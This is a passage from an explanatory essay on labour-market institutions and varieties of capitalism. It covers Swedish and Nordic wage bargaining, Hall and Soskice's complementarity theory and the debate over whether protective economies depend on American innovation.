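Sweden also never applied the whole programme consistently. Erixon dates the programme's golden age from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. *Functionality, Limits and Contradictions of Active Labor Market Policies* doubts that retraining and relocation would have prevented mass unemployment if the state had not hired so many people, and finds that the policy had serious consequences for some groups of workers. Still, Rehn and Meidner built a labour institution that was meant to close firms, which shows that a strong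 union movement does not have to defend existing jobs against new technology.

### Why the level of bargaining matters

The Rehn-Meidner model depended on wage restraint by unions that were strong enough to refuse it. In 1988, Lars Calmfors and John Driffill explained why very centralized and very decentralized bargaining might both produce restraint, while industry-level bargaining might not.

If a union that negotiates with a single furniture maker wins a large rise, the firm has to raise its prices, customers switch to other furniture makers and union members lose their jobs. A union that bargains for the whole furniture industry has less to fear, because every domestic producer's costs rise together and customers have nowhere cheaper to go. Its members gain while furniture buyers pay more. A union that represents the entire workforce cannot pass the cost to outsiders, because its own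 members buy the furniture and become unemployed if higher wages destroy jobs. Calmfors and Driffill therefore expected wages and unemployment to be highest under industry-level bargaining, the intermediate level, so that a graph of either against centralization would be hump-shaped.

Foreign trade flattens the hump. If customers can buy imported furniture, a furniture industry union that pushes up wages risks losing jobs nearly as much as a union in a single firm does. Industry bargaining should therefore do less harm in a small open economy, at least in industries that compete with imports.

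The economist David Soskice objected in 1990 that Calmfors and Driffill had measured the formal centralization of wage bargaining rather than its coordination. In Japan and Switzerland, wage talks were formally decentralized, but large companies and employer associations coordinated them behind the scenes. Later comparisons, including one by the OECD in 1997, found no reliable hump-shaped pattern. The evidence for coordination is stronger. Barth and Moene (2012), in *Employment as a Price or a Prize of Equality*, found that employment was higher where wage bargaining was more coordinated, even after controlling for inequality and for fixed differences between countries and years. This is a correlation, and high employment may make coordination easier to sustain.

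### Breakdown and repair

Swedish central bargaining broke down first where firms were most exposed to world markets. In 1983 the engineering employers left the national talks and signed a separate agreement with the metalworkers' union. They wanted to pay more for scarce skills, but LO had by then moved from equal pay for equal work towards smaller pay differences between all workers, regardless of skill. The employers were therefore rebelling partly against a policy that Rehn and Meidner had not proposed, since their argument did not justify equal pay for different work.

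Politics also mattered. Carleton College's *The Erosion of the Rehn-Meidner Model* connects the breakdown with strikes, codetermination and the unions' plan for wage-earner funds, which would have used company profits to buy shares for employees collectively. The employers' federation had the resources to resist, and it later withdrew from corporatist bodies altogether. *Labor and the Nordic Model* argues that critics forget how much the system always depended on employers, who could end it by leaving the central talks.

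Dutch bargaining moved in the other direction. In November 1982, with unemployment rising fast and a new government threatening to intervene in wages, union and employer leaders reached an agreement at Wassenaar. Unions gave up automatic pay rises for inflation, and employers agreed to negotiate shorter working hours. Some scholars read the Dutch reforms of the 1980s as the dismantling of the welfare state. Katzenstein sees them as one more adjustment in a long series and cites research by Torben Iversen and Anne Wren, who deny that a free-market strategy explains the later fall in unemployment. Workers still lost part of the pay they would otherwise have received, and although the bargaining system survived, unions could obtain less through it.

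The early 1990s were a harder test for the Nordic countries. After a credit boom, property prices collapsed and banks failed. Finland also lost most of its trade with the Soviet Union. Between 1990 and 1993 unemployment rose from under 2 percent to about 8 percent in Sweden and from about 3 percent to more than 16 percent in Finland. Both countries gave up their fixed exchange rates in 1992. Bad financial policy was a major cause of the crisis, so the crisis is weak evidence that labour institutions had failed under competition.

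Swedish employers and unions then rebuilt coordination in a different form. Under the Industry Agreement of 1997, manufacturing unions and employers negotiate first, on a fixed timetable and with help from independent mediators. Their settlement becomes the norm for the rest of the economy. The engineering employers, who had left the old system in 1983, helped to found the new one. An independent central bank with an inflation target gave both sides a reason to cooperate, because it would raise interest rates if wages rose too much. Barth and colleagues describe the result as a return to coordination with a less formal central structure. They report that collective agreements covered 93 percent of Swedish employees.

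Other parts of the old model did not come back. Erixon notes that Sweden kept tight macroeconomic policy and selective employment programmes in the 1990s and 2000s but no longer achieved full employment.

Denmark's reforms of the 1990s became known as flexicurity. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, unemployment benefits are generous for the low-paid, and the state requires unemployed people to join training or job programmes. Katzenstein cites Anton Hemerijck and Martin Schludi's finding that Danish and Dutch leaders negotiated reforms in several policy areas at once and that the reforms reinforced each other. The Danish system protects workers mainly between jobs, so it is a poor example of strict dismissal protection surviving competition. Magnusson, in *The Swedish Labour Market Model in a Globalised World*, makes a similar point about Sweden, whose policy aims to protect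 employment "rather than particular jobs". Swedish law, however, restricts dismissals more than Danish law does.

### Whether large countries can do the same

Small size made much of this easier. Katzenstein remarks that all the important political players in a small country can be invited to the same social gathering. If corporatism also needs a shared memory of depression and occupation, a large country that has never felt so threatened would find it very hard to copy.

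Small size alone did not give Iceland the broad bargaining and culture of consensus that Katzenstein had described. According to *The Corporatist Model and Its Value* (2010), business dominated the country's narrow corporatist arrangements, which suited a free-market programme that ended in the financial crash. In *Small State Discourses in the International Political Economy*, Lee and Smith (2010) question more generally whether smallness gives states any inherent qualities.

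Large countries have sometimes bargained this way too. Italy and Spain returned to centralized wage bargaining in the 1990s, after a European currency crisis and under pressure to qualify for monetary union. Their governments and employers had learned that they could not impose lower inflation, and their weakened unions were ready to try something new. Katzenstein reports Anke Hassel's finding that such pacts were stable in Italy but unstable in Spain. They were also unstable in small countries such as Belgium and Sweden, so size does not explain the difference.

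A common threat seems to matter more than population size, provided that employers, unions and government all recognize it and none of them can escape it alone. The cases from Italy and Spain, both large countries, concern wages and inflation, where a pact can work within a year or two. They are weaker evidence that a large country could build something like Sweden's retraining and near-universal agreements, which took decades and required organizations that most large countries lack.

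### Finland and the strike at Tesla

Finland had one of the stable pacts of the 1990s, but its employers' confederation stopped making national wage agreements in the following decades. In 2024 Petteri Orpo's right-wing coalition, in office since June 2023, passed legislation that limited political strikes to 24 hours and raised the fines for unlawful strikes, despite weeks of industrial action that closed ports and stopped much of the country's exports. Since January 2025 the law has also given firms outside the employer associations more freedom to depart from sectoral terms through local agreements.

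The government also wanted the export industries to set the limit for pay rises elsewhere, as they do in Sweden. Swedish employers and unions negotiated that norm, while Finnish unions fought a government that wanted to support it by statute. Ministers defended the programme as necessary for employment and competitiveness. Finland is therefore still a current example of the pressure that convergence theorists describe, although that pressure came through an election and a parliamentary majority, which another election could reverse.

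In Sweden the challenge comes from a single foreign company, Tesla. The metalworkers' union IF Metall called a strike at Tesla's repair workshops in October 2023 because the company refused to sign a collective agreement. Sweden has no statutory minimum wage and no procedure for extending agreements to employers who stay out, so unions have to make employers sign. Swedish law allows other unions to take sympathy action. Dockworkers refused to unload Tesla's cars, electricians stopped servicing its charging stations and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates. Unions in Denmark, Norway and Finland joined in.

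The American retailer Toys "R" Us refused to sign a collective agreement in Sweden in 1995 but gave in after about three months. Tesla had still not signed one in October 2025, two years into a strike, and had kept its workshops open with replacements and mechanics who had not joined it. The dispute involves very few workers and has hardly changed the share of Swedes covered by collective agreements. It matters because it shows other employers that a company with enough money, and enough staff willing to work, can hold out for years.

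## Comparative institutional advantage

Most employers in Sweden have signed the kind of agreement that Tesla refuses to sign. One reason is union pressure. Another, Hall and Soskice suggest, is that many firms in coordinated market economies profit from the institutions that constrain them. In the race-to-the-bottom game, *b* is the benefit that a country gets from strict rules whatever its rivals do. Hall and Soskice's theory explains why *b* might be large in Germany and close to zero in the United States.

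### How German institutions fit together

A firm that wants to keep its skilled staff through a recession needs investors who will accept a few bad years. Hall and Soskice call this kind of funding patient capital. It is risky for investors, who cannot tell from a balance sheet whether a loss-making company is developing a good product or simply failing. In Germany they could ask those who knew the company well, such as its suppliers, its industry association and the other firms that owned its shares. Managers who misled them would lose the reputation they needed to raise money. Friendly shareholders also held large blocks of shares, which made hostile takeovers rare.

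Few people would spend years learning specialized skills, such as how to run one company's machinery, if they expected to lose the job soon afterwards. Patient capital makes a promise of long employment believable, and a works council's rights over layoffs and working conditions help to reassure workers. Secure employees are also more willing to suggest improvements that might change their own jobs.

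A company that trains an apprentice for several years may lose her to a competitor that trains nobody and offers slightly more pay. If companies expect this, they will train too few people. A single firm cannot solve this problem, but industry-wide wages reduce it by making it harder to outbid the company that did the training. Employer associations and unions also supervise the training system, press large firms to take apprentices and agree on what each qualification must cover, so apprentices whose firm does not keep them can find work elsewhere.

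German employees stay with one firm for a long time, so they carry less knowledge between companies. Firms instead share technology through joint research and common standards. Contracts for joint research are hard to write in detail because nobody knows what the research will find. German courts accept unusually open-ended clauses in such contracts if the clauses are based on the industry association's standards.

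American firms solve the same problems with a different set of institutions. Investors judge a company largely by its published profits, and managers can cut staff when profits fall. Workers therefore prefer general skills that any employer will pay for, and engineers spread technology by changing jobs. Antitrust law long discouraged the German approach. Until Congress changed the rules in 1984, American companies that collaborated closely on research risked paying triple damages.

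Hall and Soskice do not claim that either system makes a country richer. In their data, CMEs grew faster on average from 1961 to 1973, at 5.1 percent a year against 4.3 percent in LMEs, but LMEs grew faster from 1985 to 1998, at 3.2 percent against 2.3 percent.

### Complementarity

Two institutions are complementary when the presence of one raises the return to the other. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be what an economy produces, where *x* is 1 if firms have long-term finance and 0 if they do not, and *y* is 1 if they offer secure skilled jobs and 0 if they do not. The two institutions are complementary if

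*F*(1, 1) − *F*(0, 1) > *F*(1, 0) − *F*(0, 0)

The left side is what long-term finance adds when jobs are secure, and the right side is what it adds when they are not. Rearranging the terms gives the same condition for secure jobs, so complementarity always works in both directions. The following numbers are invented:

| | No secure skilled jobs | Secure skilled jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **No long-term finance** | 10 | 7 |
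| **Long-term finance** | 8 | 11 |

Long-term finance lowers output by 2 when jobs are insecure, because investors tolerate low profits and the firm gains no committed workforce in return. When jobs are secure, it raises output by 4. Secure jobs lower output by 3 if firms lack long-term finance, because a firm has to satisfy impatient shareholders in a recession but cannot cut staff. With long-term finance, they raise output by 3.

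An economy with both institutions or neither would therefore lose output by changing only one. If the government of an economy at 10 introduced job security and left finance alone, output would fall to 7, and voters might conclude that job security does not work. If the government of an economy at 11 made dismissal easy and left finance alone, output would fall to 8. The economy at 10 would gain 1 by adopting both institutions, but it would have to change them together or go through a period of lower output first.

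For both systems to last, mixed systems have to perform worse than either complete one. Complementarity alone does not guarantee this. Suppose that output were 10 with neither institution, 12 with long-term finance alone, 11 with secure jobs alone and 15 with both. The institutions would be complementary, since finance adds 4 when jobs are secure and only 2 when they are not. But each reform would raise output by itself, so every country could reach 15 one step at a time.

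Complementarity also does not protect a system from changes that begin abroad. If foreign investors end long-term finance in the economy with an output of 11, output falls to 7, and the government can then raise it to 10 by giving up job security as well. Hall and Soskice warn that financial deregulation could be "the string that unravels coordinated market economies", though it is an empirical question whether labour relations must change when finance does. Firms may also defend one institution to protect another. Many German companies, for example, worked to revise the apprenticeship system rather than abolish it, because their production depended on the skills it provided.

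### Radical and incremental innovation

The best-known theory of trade explains a country's exports by its supplies of land, labour and capital. Hall and Soskice find this incomplete, because capital now moves easily across borders and countries often import and export the same kinds of goods. They propose comparative institutional advantage, the idea that a country's institutions make its firms relatively better at some kinds of production than at others.

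Their main example is innovation. Radical innovation means new products or major changes in how firms make things, and it matters most in fields such as biotechnology and software. Incremental innovation means steady, small improvements, and it matters more in fields such as machine tools and engines. An American company can hire a whole team for a risky project and dismiss it if the project fails, or it can buy another company that already has the technology. A German company would find both harder, but its experienced workers, whose jobs are secure, should be better at improving an existing product.

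To test this, Hall and Soskice used European patents in 30 fields of technology from 1983–84 and 1993–94. They measured specialization by taking each field's share of a country's patents and subtracting its share of patents worldwide. If machine tools made up 6 percent of German patents and 4 percent of the world's, for instance, Germany would score 2 points. Germany specialized in mechanical engineering, transport and machine tools, while the United States specialized in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications. Each country was generally strong in the fields where the other was weak, and both patterns changed little in ten years.

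This evidence has two weaknesses. It covers only one country of each type, so anything else that distinguishes Germany from the United States could explain the result. The test also classifies whole fields rather than individual inventions, so a minor improvement to a semiconductor counts as radical and a revolutionary engine counts as incremental.

In *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor compared more countries and rejected the theory. He found that the supposed advantage of LMEs in radical innovation depended heavily on counting the United States among them. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009) extended Taylor's work with several measures of how radical a patent was. They agreed that the prediction fails as a general rule, but found support for it in a substantial number of industries.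 The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between what Germany and the United States patent than for a difference between the two types of economy.

### What globalization should do

Hall and Soskice find three assumptions behind the view that globalization will make countries alike: that firms are much the same everywhere, that their competitiveness depends on labour costs, and that their threats to leave force governments to deregulate.

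Hall and Soskice argue that companies build their strategies around the institutions of their home country, so firms in different countries should not be assumed to be alike. British and German firms may respond differently to cheap foreign competition, as they did to a rising exchange rate.

Hall and Soskice accept that labour costs matter, but they argue that a firm that moves abroad to reduce them gives up other advantages. A German machine builder that relocates leaves behind its trained workers, its suppliers and the associations that organize its research. They expect firms from liberal market economies (LMEs) to move more readily for cheaper labour, because these firms already rely on markets and contracts, which poorer countries can usually also provide.

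Companies may also move an activity to a country whose institutions suit it, which Hall and Soskice call institutional arbitrage. Nissan put design facilities in California, and German drug companies opened research laboratories in the United States. In the other direction, General Motors chose Düsseldorf rather than Spain for an engine plant. If firms move for this reason, trade can make countries more different, because the newcomers have an interest in preserving the institutions that attracted them. These examples do not show how common such moves are compared with moves to save on wages.

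Hall and Soskice expect the conventional view of how firms' threats to leave affect politics to be right about LMEs. Firms there coordinate through markets, so they gain from deregulation and press for it, and unions are often too weak to stop them. Hall and Soskice expect employers in CMEs to be divided. Some will want deregulation, but those that rely on industry-specific skills and long-term relationships will join their workers in what political scientists call a cross-class coalition, defending the rules that protect investments in those skills and relationships.

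Policy in the 1980s and 1990s broadly fitted this prediction. Britain, the United States, New Zealand, Canada and Australia deregulated extensively, while northern Europe and Japan changed much less. Between 1974–84 and 1985–92, average union membership fell from 40 to 34 percent in the liberal market economies with available data, while it stayed at 57 percent in coordinated market economies.

But competition can weaken coordination even if employers do not campaign against it. In Hall and Soskice's example, large German manufacturers had moved some operations abroad and reorganized their supply chains, so a stoppage at one plant disrupted production at others. These companies therefore opposed lockouts, in which employers shut out their workforce during a dispute. Without the threat of a lockout, employer associations could no longer resist high wage demands, and smaller firms that could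 not afford the settlements began to leave them. Hall and Soskice expected employers and unions to negotiate a new arrangement, as their Swedish counterparts had done.

They also think that a CME can deregulate and start to rely on markets, but an LME cannot easily create coordination by passing a law. Employers and unions need years of experience to learn what to expect from each other. If that is right, repeated crises could gradually reduce the number of CMEs even if neither system performs better.

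### Do mixed systems grow more slowly?

In *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, Hall and Gingerich (2009) tested whether economies suffer when they combine institutions of different types. They gave 20 rich countries two scores for the early 1990s, one for labour relations and one for corporate governance, which covers who controls firms and how firms raise money. Each score runs from 0, for the most reliance on markets in the sample, to 1, for the most reliance on negotiation and long-term commitments.

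The scores come from factor analysis, a statistical method that infers something unobserved from several measures that tend to move together. The labour score combines two measures of coordination in wage bargaining with the share of employees who have held their job for less than a year. The governance score combines the legal rights of ordinary shareholders, the share of companies without a controlling shareholder and the size of the stock market.

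| Country | Labour relations | Corporate governance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| United Kingdom | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Denmark | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sweden | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| France | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Italy | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Austria | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two kinds of coordination are closely correlated, at an estimated 0.81. But some scores look odd. Sweden scores about the same as France on labour relations and below Italy, even though its unions and employers bargain for almost the whole workforce. Frequent job changes count as a sign of market coordination, which lowers the scores of countries like Denmark that combine strong unions with easy dismissal.

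Hall and Gingerich then related the scores to annual growth in GDP per person from 1971 to 1997, controlling for initial income, foreign demand, inflation and other influences. In one of their four main models, when the control variables are at their averages, predicted growth in percent is

2.99 − 1.78*L* − 2.38*G* + 4.00*LG*

where *L* is the labour score and *G* the governance score. The last term measures complementarity, because it makes the effect of each score depend on the other. The equation gives these growth rates for the four extreme cases:

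| | Market labour relations | Coordinated labour relations |
|---|---|---|
| **Market governance** | 2.99% | 1.21% |
| **Coordinated governance** | 0.61% | 2.83% |

Both complete systems do well and both mixed ones do badly, as the theory requires. The complementarity term was also positive in the other three models (3.18, 2.73 and 2.87), and it was about as large after 1985 as before.

The two low growth rates, however, are estimates for hypothetical countries, extrapolated far beyond the data. None of the 20 countries combined fully market-based labour relations with fully coordinated governance, or the reverse. Belgium had the largest gap between its two scores, at 0.50 and 0.77.

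With control variables at their averages, the equation predicts growth of about 2.6 percent for Germany but only 1.9 percent for Sweden and Denmark, because their scores lie nearer the middle. Scholars usually treat the Nordic countries as successful CMEs, but by this measure they are partly mixed systems and should grow more slowly.

The results also depend somewhat on which countries the sample includes. The term for complementarity stayed positive whichever countries Hall and Gingerich left out, and they describe the results as remarkably robust. But in the random-effects model that also controls for political institutions, the term was no longer statistically significant once they removed either Denmark or Italy.

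Each country also has only one pair of scores for the whole period, so a researcher cannot check whether growth rose or fell in a country after its institutions changed, or easily rule out other lasting differences between countries. Hall and Gingerich chose fixed scores because better data did not exist, and they point out that wage coordination varied substantially over the period in only three of the countries they could check. The regressions are reasonable evidence that institutions work in combination, but weak evidence about how much a particular reform would reduce growth.

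Hall and Gingerich also compared the 1980s with the 1990s and early 2000s to see whether the two types were becoming alike:

| Average | CMEs, earlier | CMEs, later | LMEs, earlier | LMEs, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining coverage (%) | 76 | 75 | 58 | 48 |
| Strictness of employment protection | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stock market value (% of GDP) | 28 | 69 | 47 | 79 |
| Income inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

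They conclude that practices did not converge dramatically, which is fair for bargaining coverage, where the gap between the averages grew from 18 to 27 points. The gap in inequality also grew. But the gap in employment protection shrank by almost a third, entirely because CMEs loosened their rules, and the gap in stock market size nearly halved.

### Power and conflict

The theory's critics, among them the political scientist Chris Howell, objected that it explains institutions by the economic problems they solve and neglects power and conflict. Hall and Soskice define complementarity by total returns to the economy, regardless of who receives them. Suppose that owners get 4 of the 11 units in the economy with long-term finance and secure jobs, but would get 6 of the 10 units in the economy with neither. They would gain by abolishing both institutions, even though the economy as a whole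 would lose. The two institutions would then survive only if workers, voters or the state could stop the owners.

Hall and Thelen (2009), in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*, accept much of this in their reply. They agree that an institution's present usefulness rarely explains its origin. German employers loudly opposed the laws of the 1950s that strengthened workers' rights on the shop floor. On their account, once the laws were in force, employers adapted by concentrating on expensive, high-quality goods. Most large manufacturers came to support works councils because this kind of production relied on them.

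Hall and Thelen think a useful institution lasts only if it also benefits a coalition strong enough to defend it. That coalition has to keep mobilizing support because firms constantly test how much they can get away with. Employers are central to this politics, they argue, because capitalist institutions rarely survive without the support of at least some powerful firms.

Employers' preferences depend partly on the institutions they already have. Hall and Thelen cite Peter Swenson's comparison of pensions in Sweden and the United States. Central bargaining stopped Swedish firms from using higher wages to compete for skilled workers, so they offered company pensions instead. When this became too expensive, employers were willing to support generous public pensions. American firms bargained separately, and those that used company pensions to attract skilled staff had little reason to want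 a public scheme that gave the same benefit to everyone.

Michel Goyer found a similar difference between France and Germany. French managers faced weak works councils and could reorganize their companies quickly, so many accepted rules that made hostile takeovers easier. German managers adopted international accounting standards but defended the German system's protections against takeovers, because strong works councils and unions would have made it hard to restructure as fast as new owners might demand.

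Institutions can also change while the law stays the same. Hall and Thelen call it defection when firms stop following a practice, as small metalworking companies did when they left their employer associations. In reinterpretation, people keep a rule but give it a new meaning. German law lets a company depart from an industry agreement if the change favours the worker, which traditionally meant higher pay. Some employers began to argue that, when unemployment was high, lower pay in return for a job guarantee also favoured workers. The courts had rejected this argument by the time Hall and Thelen wrote. But employers and works councils had gained more room to bargain locally in other ways, including over working hours since 1984.

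This reply makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. Hall and Thelen consider "liberalization" too crude a label, because it covers reforms as different as local bargaining, privatization and benefit cuts, which often do not occur together. They treat firms' continued ability to coordinate as the main sign that a coordinated market economy has survived, and they regard some rule changes as necessary to preserve coordination. But a company that negotiates lower pay with its works council is still coordinating with its workforce, so such an economy can survive by their standard while its workers lose much of what they once gained from its institutions.

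## Whether protective economies depend on innovation elsewhere

Hall and Soskice explain how institutions within a country fit together. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, argue that a country's institutions also depend on what other countries choose. In their model, some countries can protect their people from risk because another country, which protects its own people less, develops the technology that everyone uses. They call the less protective system "cutthroat" capitalism and the more protective one "cuddly" capitalism. If they are right, the Nordic countries show that protective institutions can survive open competition, but not that every country could have them at once.

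### Rewards and insurance

An entrepreneur who works hard is more likely to invent something, but nobody else can observe her effort. If she earns the same whether she succeeds or fails, she has no financial reason to work hard. If she earns much more when she succeeds, she works harder but bears the risk of failure. Each government in the model therefore chooses between strong rewards, which bring more innovation, and insurance, which protects people who fail.

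Inventions also help other countries. In the basic version of the model, the most advanced country's technology is the world's frontier, and every other country can build on it. The following game, with invented numbers, shows how this affects the choice between rewards and insurance. A's result is listed first.

| | B rewards success | B insures |
|---|---|---|
| **A rewards success** | 7, 7 | 7, 9 |
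| **A insures** | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

If B rewards success, A gets 9 by insuring its entrepreneurs and 7 by rewarding them, because it can use B's inventions either way. If B insures, the frontier advances slowly, and A gets 7 by rewarding success and 6 by insuring. Each country does best by choosing the opposite of the other, so two identical countries end up with different institutions and neither gains by changing. In the race to the bottom, by contrast, lax rules were best whatever the rival did.

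### Why followers grow as fast as the leader

In the full model, a country's technology grows each year at the rate

*g* × (*F*/*T*)ᵠ

where *T* is the country's own technology, *F* is the frontier, *g* depends on how strongly the country rewards success, and the exponent *φ* measures how much it gains from being behind. At the frontier, *F*/*T* is 1 and the country grows at the rate *g*. A country further back grows faster than its own *g*, because there are more foreign ideas that it has not yet used.

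Acemoglu and colleagues set *g* at 2.1 percent for a country with strong rewards, to match American growth from 1970 to 2005. Their estimates imply a *g* of about 1.7 percent for a country with insurance, and a *φ* of 0.51. If a country that starts level with the leader chooses insurance, it falls behind until its income is about 68 percent of the leader's. At that point copying has raised its growth to 2.1 percent, and the gap stays constant.

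If the leader also chose insurance, it would have no more advanced economy's innovation to draw on. The table uses the same values for both cases and shows how much lower a country's income would be than if it had kept strong rewards.

| Years after choosing insurance | Follower, while the leader keeps strong rewards | Leader, if no other country takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 22% | 31% |
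| 200 | 29% | 53% |
| In the long run | 32% | Keeps growing |

The follower's loss is limited, unlike the leader's, so better insurance can outweigh it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, people in a follower country that starts close enough to the leader are poorer than people in the leader country but better off overall.

The leader's loss becomes much larger than the follower's only after a long time, so the result holds only if governments are very patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that governments discount the future by 1 percent a year. At 2 percent, with the other values unchanged, their condition for the leader to prefer strong rewards fails, and the leader would also choose insurance.

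The estimate of how much insurance slows innovation is also weaker than it looks, because it attributes the income gap between 20 OECD countries and the United States to insurance without testing whether insurance caused it. The estimate also assumes that all 20 countries had chosen insurance.

### Which countries get to be followers

If two countries start with the same technology, either could become the leader, and politics can decide which does. If a social democratic party in one country rules out large differences in income between successful and unsuccessful entrepreneurs, the other country can no longer wait for it to lead, so it chooses strong rewards itself. *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier 2012), the working paper that preceded the article, argues that unions can play the same role. The constraint benefits the country that has it and leaves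 unsuccessful entrepreneurs in the other country worse off. A country's size may also matter, since a large country's innovators add more to world growth and the country loses more by leaving the lead to a small one.

Poor countries may start with strong rewards and introduce social insurance later. When a country is far behind, extra effort brings rapid growth, so delaying insurance is worthwhile. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why South Korea and Taiwan built stronger social insurance only after they had industrialized, though they add that democratization was also important.

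The model applies less directly to German or Swedish labour law than its labels suggest. It concerns inequality between successful and unsuccessful entrepreneurs, and Acemoglu and colleagues state that they do not mean overall inequality or the lack of a safety net for the poor. A country could let founders become very rich and still have works councils, high bargaining coverage and generous unemployment benefits. The model implies that such a country could lead in innovation, unless these institutions also reduce the rewards for it.

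### Access to the frontier

Followers can sustain insurance only as long as they can use the leader's technology. The exponent *φ* measures how much they gain from it, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that different systems are more likely to coexist when *φ* is large. With the paper's other parameter values held constant, lowering *φ* from 0.51 to 0.25 would lead a follower to insure only some of its entrepreneurs. At 0.1, it would insure none and adopt the leader's system.

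A country cut off from foreign technology altogether would, like the leader, have to rely on its own innovators for all its growth. This could happen if the leader restricted exports of its technology, or if firms became better at keeping their methods secret. Protective institutions that had survived decades of open trade might then come under pressure because the economy had become less open.

The leader's firms can also charge followers for patented products, and a follower that pays the full value of an invention gains little from it. The basic model leaves out these payments because its countries do not trade and get foreign ideas for free.

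### The example of medicines

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the pharmaceutical industry. Once a company has developed a drug, selling it in another country requires no further research. The other OECD countries controlled drug prices, while Congress had barred the American government from negotiating them. In one comparison, brand-name drugs were about 24 percent cheaper on Canadian pharmacy websites than on American ones. In 2006 pharmaceutical companies spent 21.8 percent of their sales on research in the United States, 10.4 percent in Germany and 11.1 percent in Sweden. On this reading, American patients pay for research that benefits patients everywhere.

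However, British companies spent 23.1 percent, more than American ones, even though Britain controlled prices. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that the figures are volatile, with the American ratio as low as 8 percent in some years.

The industry also shows that rewards for innovation can come from outside the innovator's country. European companies had 24 percent of the North American market in 1999, so a Swedish company could charge American prices while its employees kept Swedish protections. Such a company would depend on the United States more for customers than for ideas. If it lost access to that market, it might do less research even if it could still use every American invention.

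### Are the Nordic countries followers?

The working paper based its claim of American leadership partly on patents registered in the United States and on GDP per person. In *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?* (December 2012), Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä objected to both measures because American companies naturally file more patents at home and GDP per person depends on how many hours people work. They preferred triadic patents, which cover inventions filed for protection in the United States, Europe and Japan.

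| | United States | Sweden | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triadic patents per million people, 2008 | 48.7 | 88.3 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Business research spending, % of GDP, 2008 | 2.01 | 2.78 | 1.91 | 2.77 |
| Researchers per 1,000 employed, 2008 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 16.2 |
| Output per hour in manufacturing without ICT, 2007 (US = 100) | 100 | 93 | 62 | 113 |
| Output per hour in finance and business services, 2007 (US = 100) | 100 | 74 | 70 | 38 |

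Sweden and Finland do at least as well as the United States on most of these measures, apart from finance and business services. Denmark is a less convincing example because its manufacturing productivity was far below the American level. The manufacturing figures also exclude information and communications technology, where many people would expect the United States to lead.

The Nordic advantage in patents varies by country and year. The US National Science Foundation's table *Triadic patents, by size of economy (GDP) and population* puts Finland at 122 triadic patents per million people in 2003, Sweden at 90 and the United States at 66, but Denmark at only 37 and Norway at 25. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) ranks Sweden second, the United States third, Finland seventh and Denmark ninth. Sweden leads the United States only narrowly, by 62.6 points to 61.7, according to kmu.admin.ch's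 *Switzerland remains the world’s most innovative country* (2025). Dehns' *European Innovation Scoreboard 2026* notes that Norway and Iceland produce less innovation than their research spending would suggest.

These figures are evidence against the idea that Nordic institutions make people innovate less, but they do not show that the Nordic countries could do without foreign technology. At 2008 rates, Sweden, Denmark and Finland together produced roughly 1,500 triadic patents, compared with nearly 15,000 in the United States. A country of five or ten million people will get most of its technology from abroad whatever its institutions are.

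Nordic innovation may also owe something to policies that are not especially protective. Maliranta and colleagues point out that Nordic countries tax capital income at a flat rate, so entrepreneurs keep more than the high taxes on wages suggest, and that Sweden abolished its wealth and inheritance taxes. Speakers at an event that ITIF (2013) described credited public investment in research and education, but also reforms that made markets more competitive and taxes more attractive to business. If these reforms mattered, the Nordic countries may combine strong rewards for innovators with strong protection for employees. The model allows this combination, although the word "cuddly" obscures it.

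### Does insurance discourage innovation?

Stiglitz (2015), in *Leaders and followers*, objects to the central assumption of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, that insurance reduces effort. Given that assumption, their conclusion that insurance reduces innovation is, in his words, "hard-wired into the model". But people who know that failure will not ruin them may be more willing to start a risky project. Even high taxes can encourage risk-taking if the state shares losses as well as gains.

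Suppose an investor can stake 100 on an invention, with equal chances of gaining 150 or losing the 100. A 40 percent tax that also refunds 40 percent of losses changes the outcomes to a gain of 90 or a loss of 60. If she was willing to take the original gamble, the tax can lead her to raise her stake to about 167, which gives her the original gains and losses after tax. This works only if the state shares the losses, and many new companies fail before they have profits to deduct them from.

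Stiglitz also thinks that scientists are motivated less by money than by recognition from their peers. Very large rewards can pull talented people into finance, where some innovations are better ways to exploit customers. Nordic countries spend heavily on education and give children from poor families a better chance of becoming researchers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept some of this. They acknowledge that better risk sharing may encourage entrepreneurship, and they call their own ideas speculative.

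Stiglitz gives other reasons for American leadership in innovation. Many leading scientists fled to the United States around the Second World War, and the government spent heavily on military research during the Cold War. The best American universities are public or non-profit. Bell Labs, which developed the transistor and the laser, belonged to a regulated telephone monopoly that in effect paid for its research through a charge on telephone service. In the late nineteenth century, the United States was very unequal but borrowed much of its technology from Europe. Germany was a leading innovator at the time, and it was also the first country to introduce social insurance.

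These examples show that important inventions can occur without strong financial rewards. Such rewards may still have had a substantial effect on American innovation as a whole, because a country can have both good public laboratories and entrepreneurs who respond to profit. In Stiglitz's own model, some countries remain behind because catching up costs more than it is worth. These followers still depend on a leader, but the leader could have Nordic institutions.

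### How to tell the accounts apart

Comparing Swedish and American growth rates cannot show whether protective economies depend on innovation elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the rates to be equal in the long run, and so would someone who thinks both systems innovate equally well.

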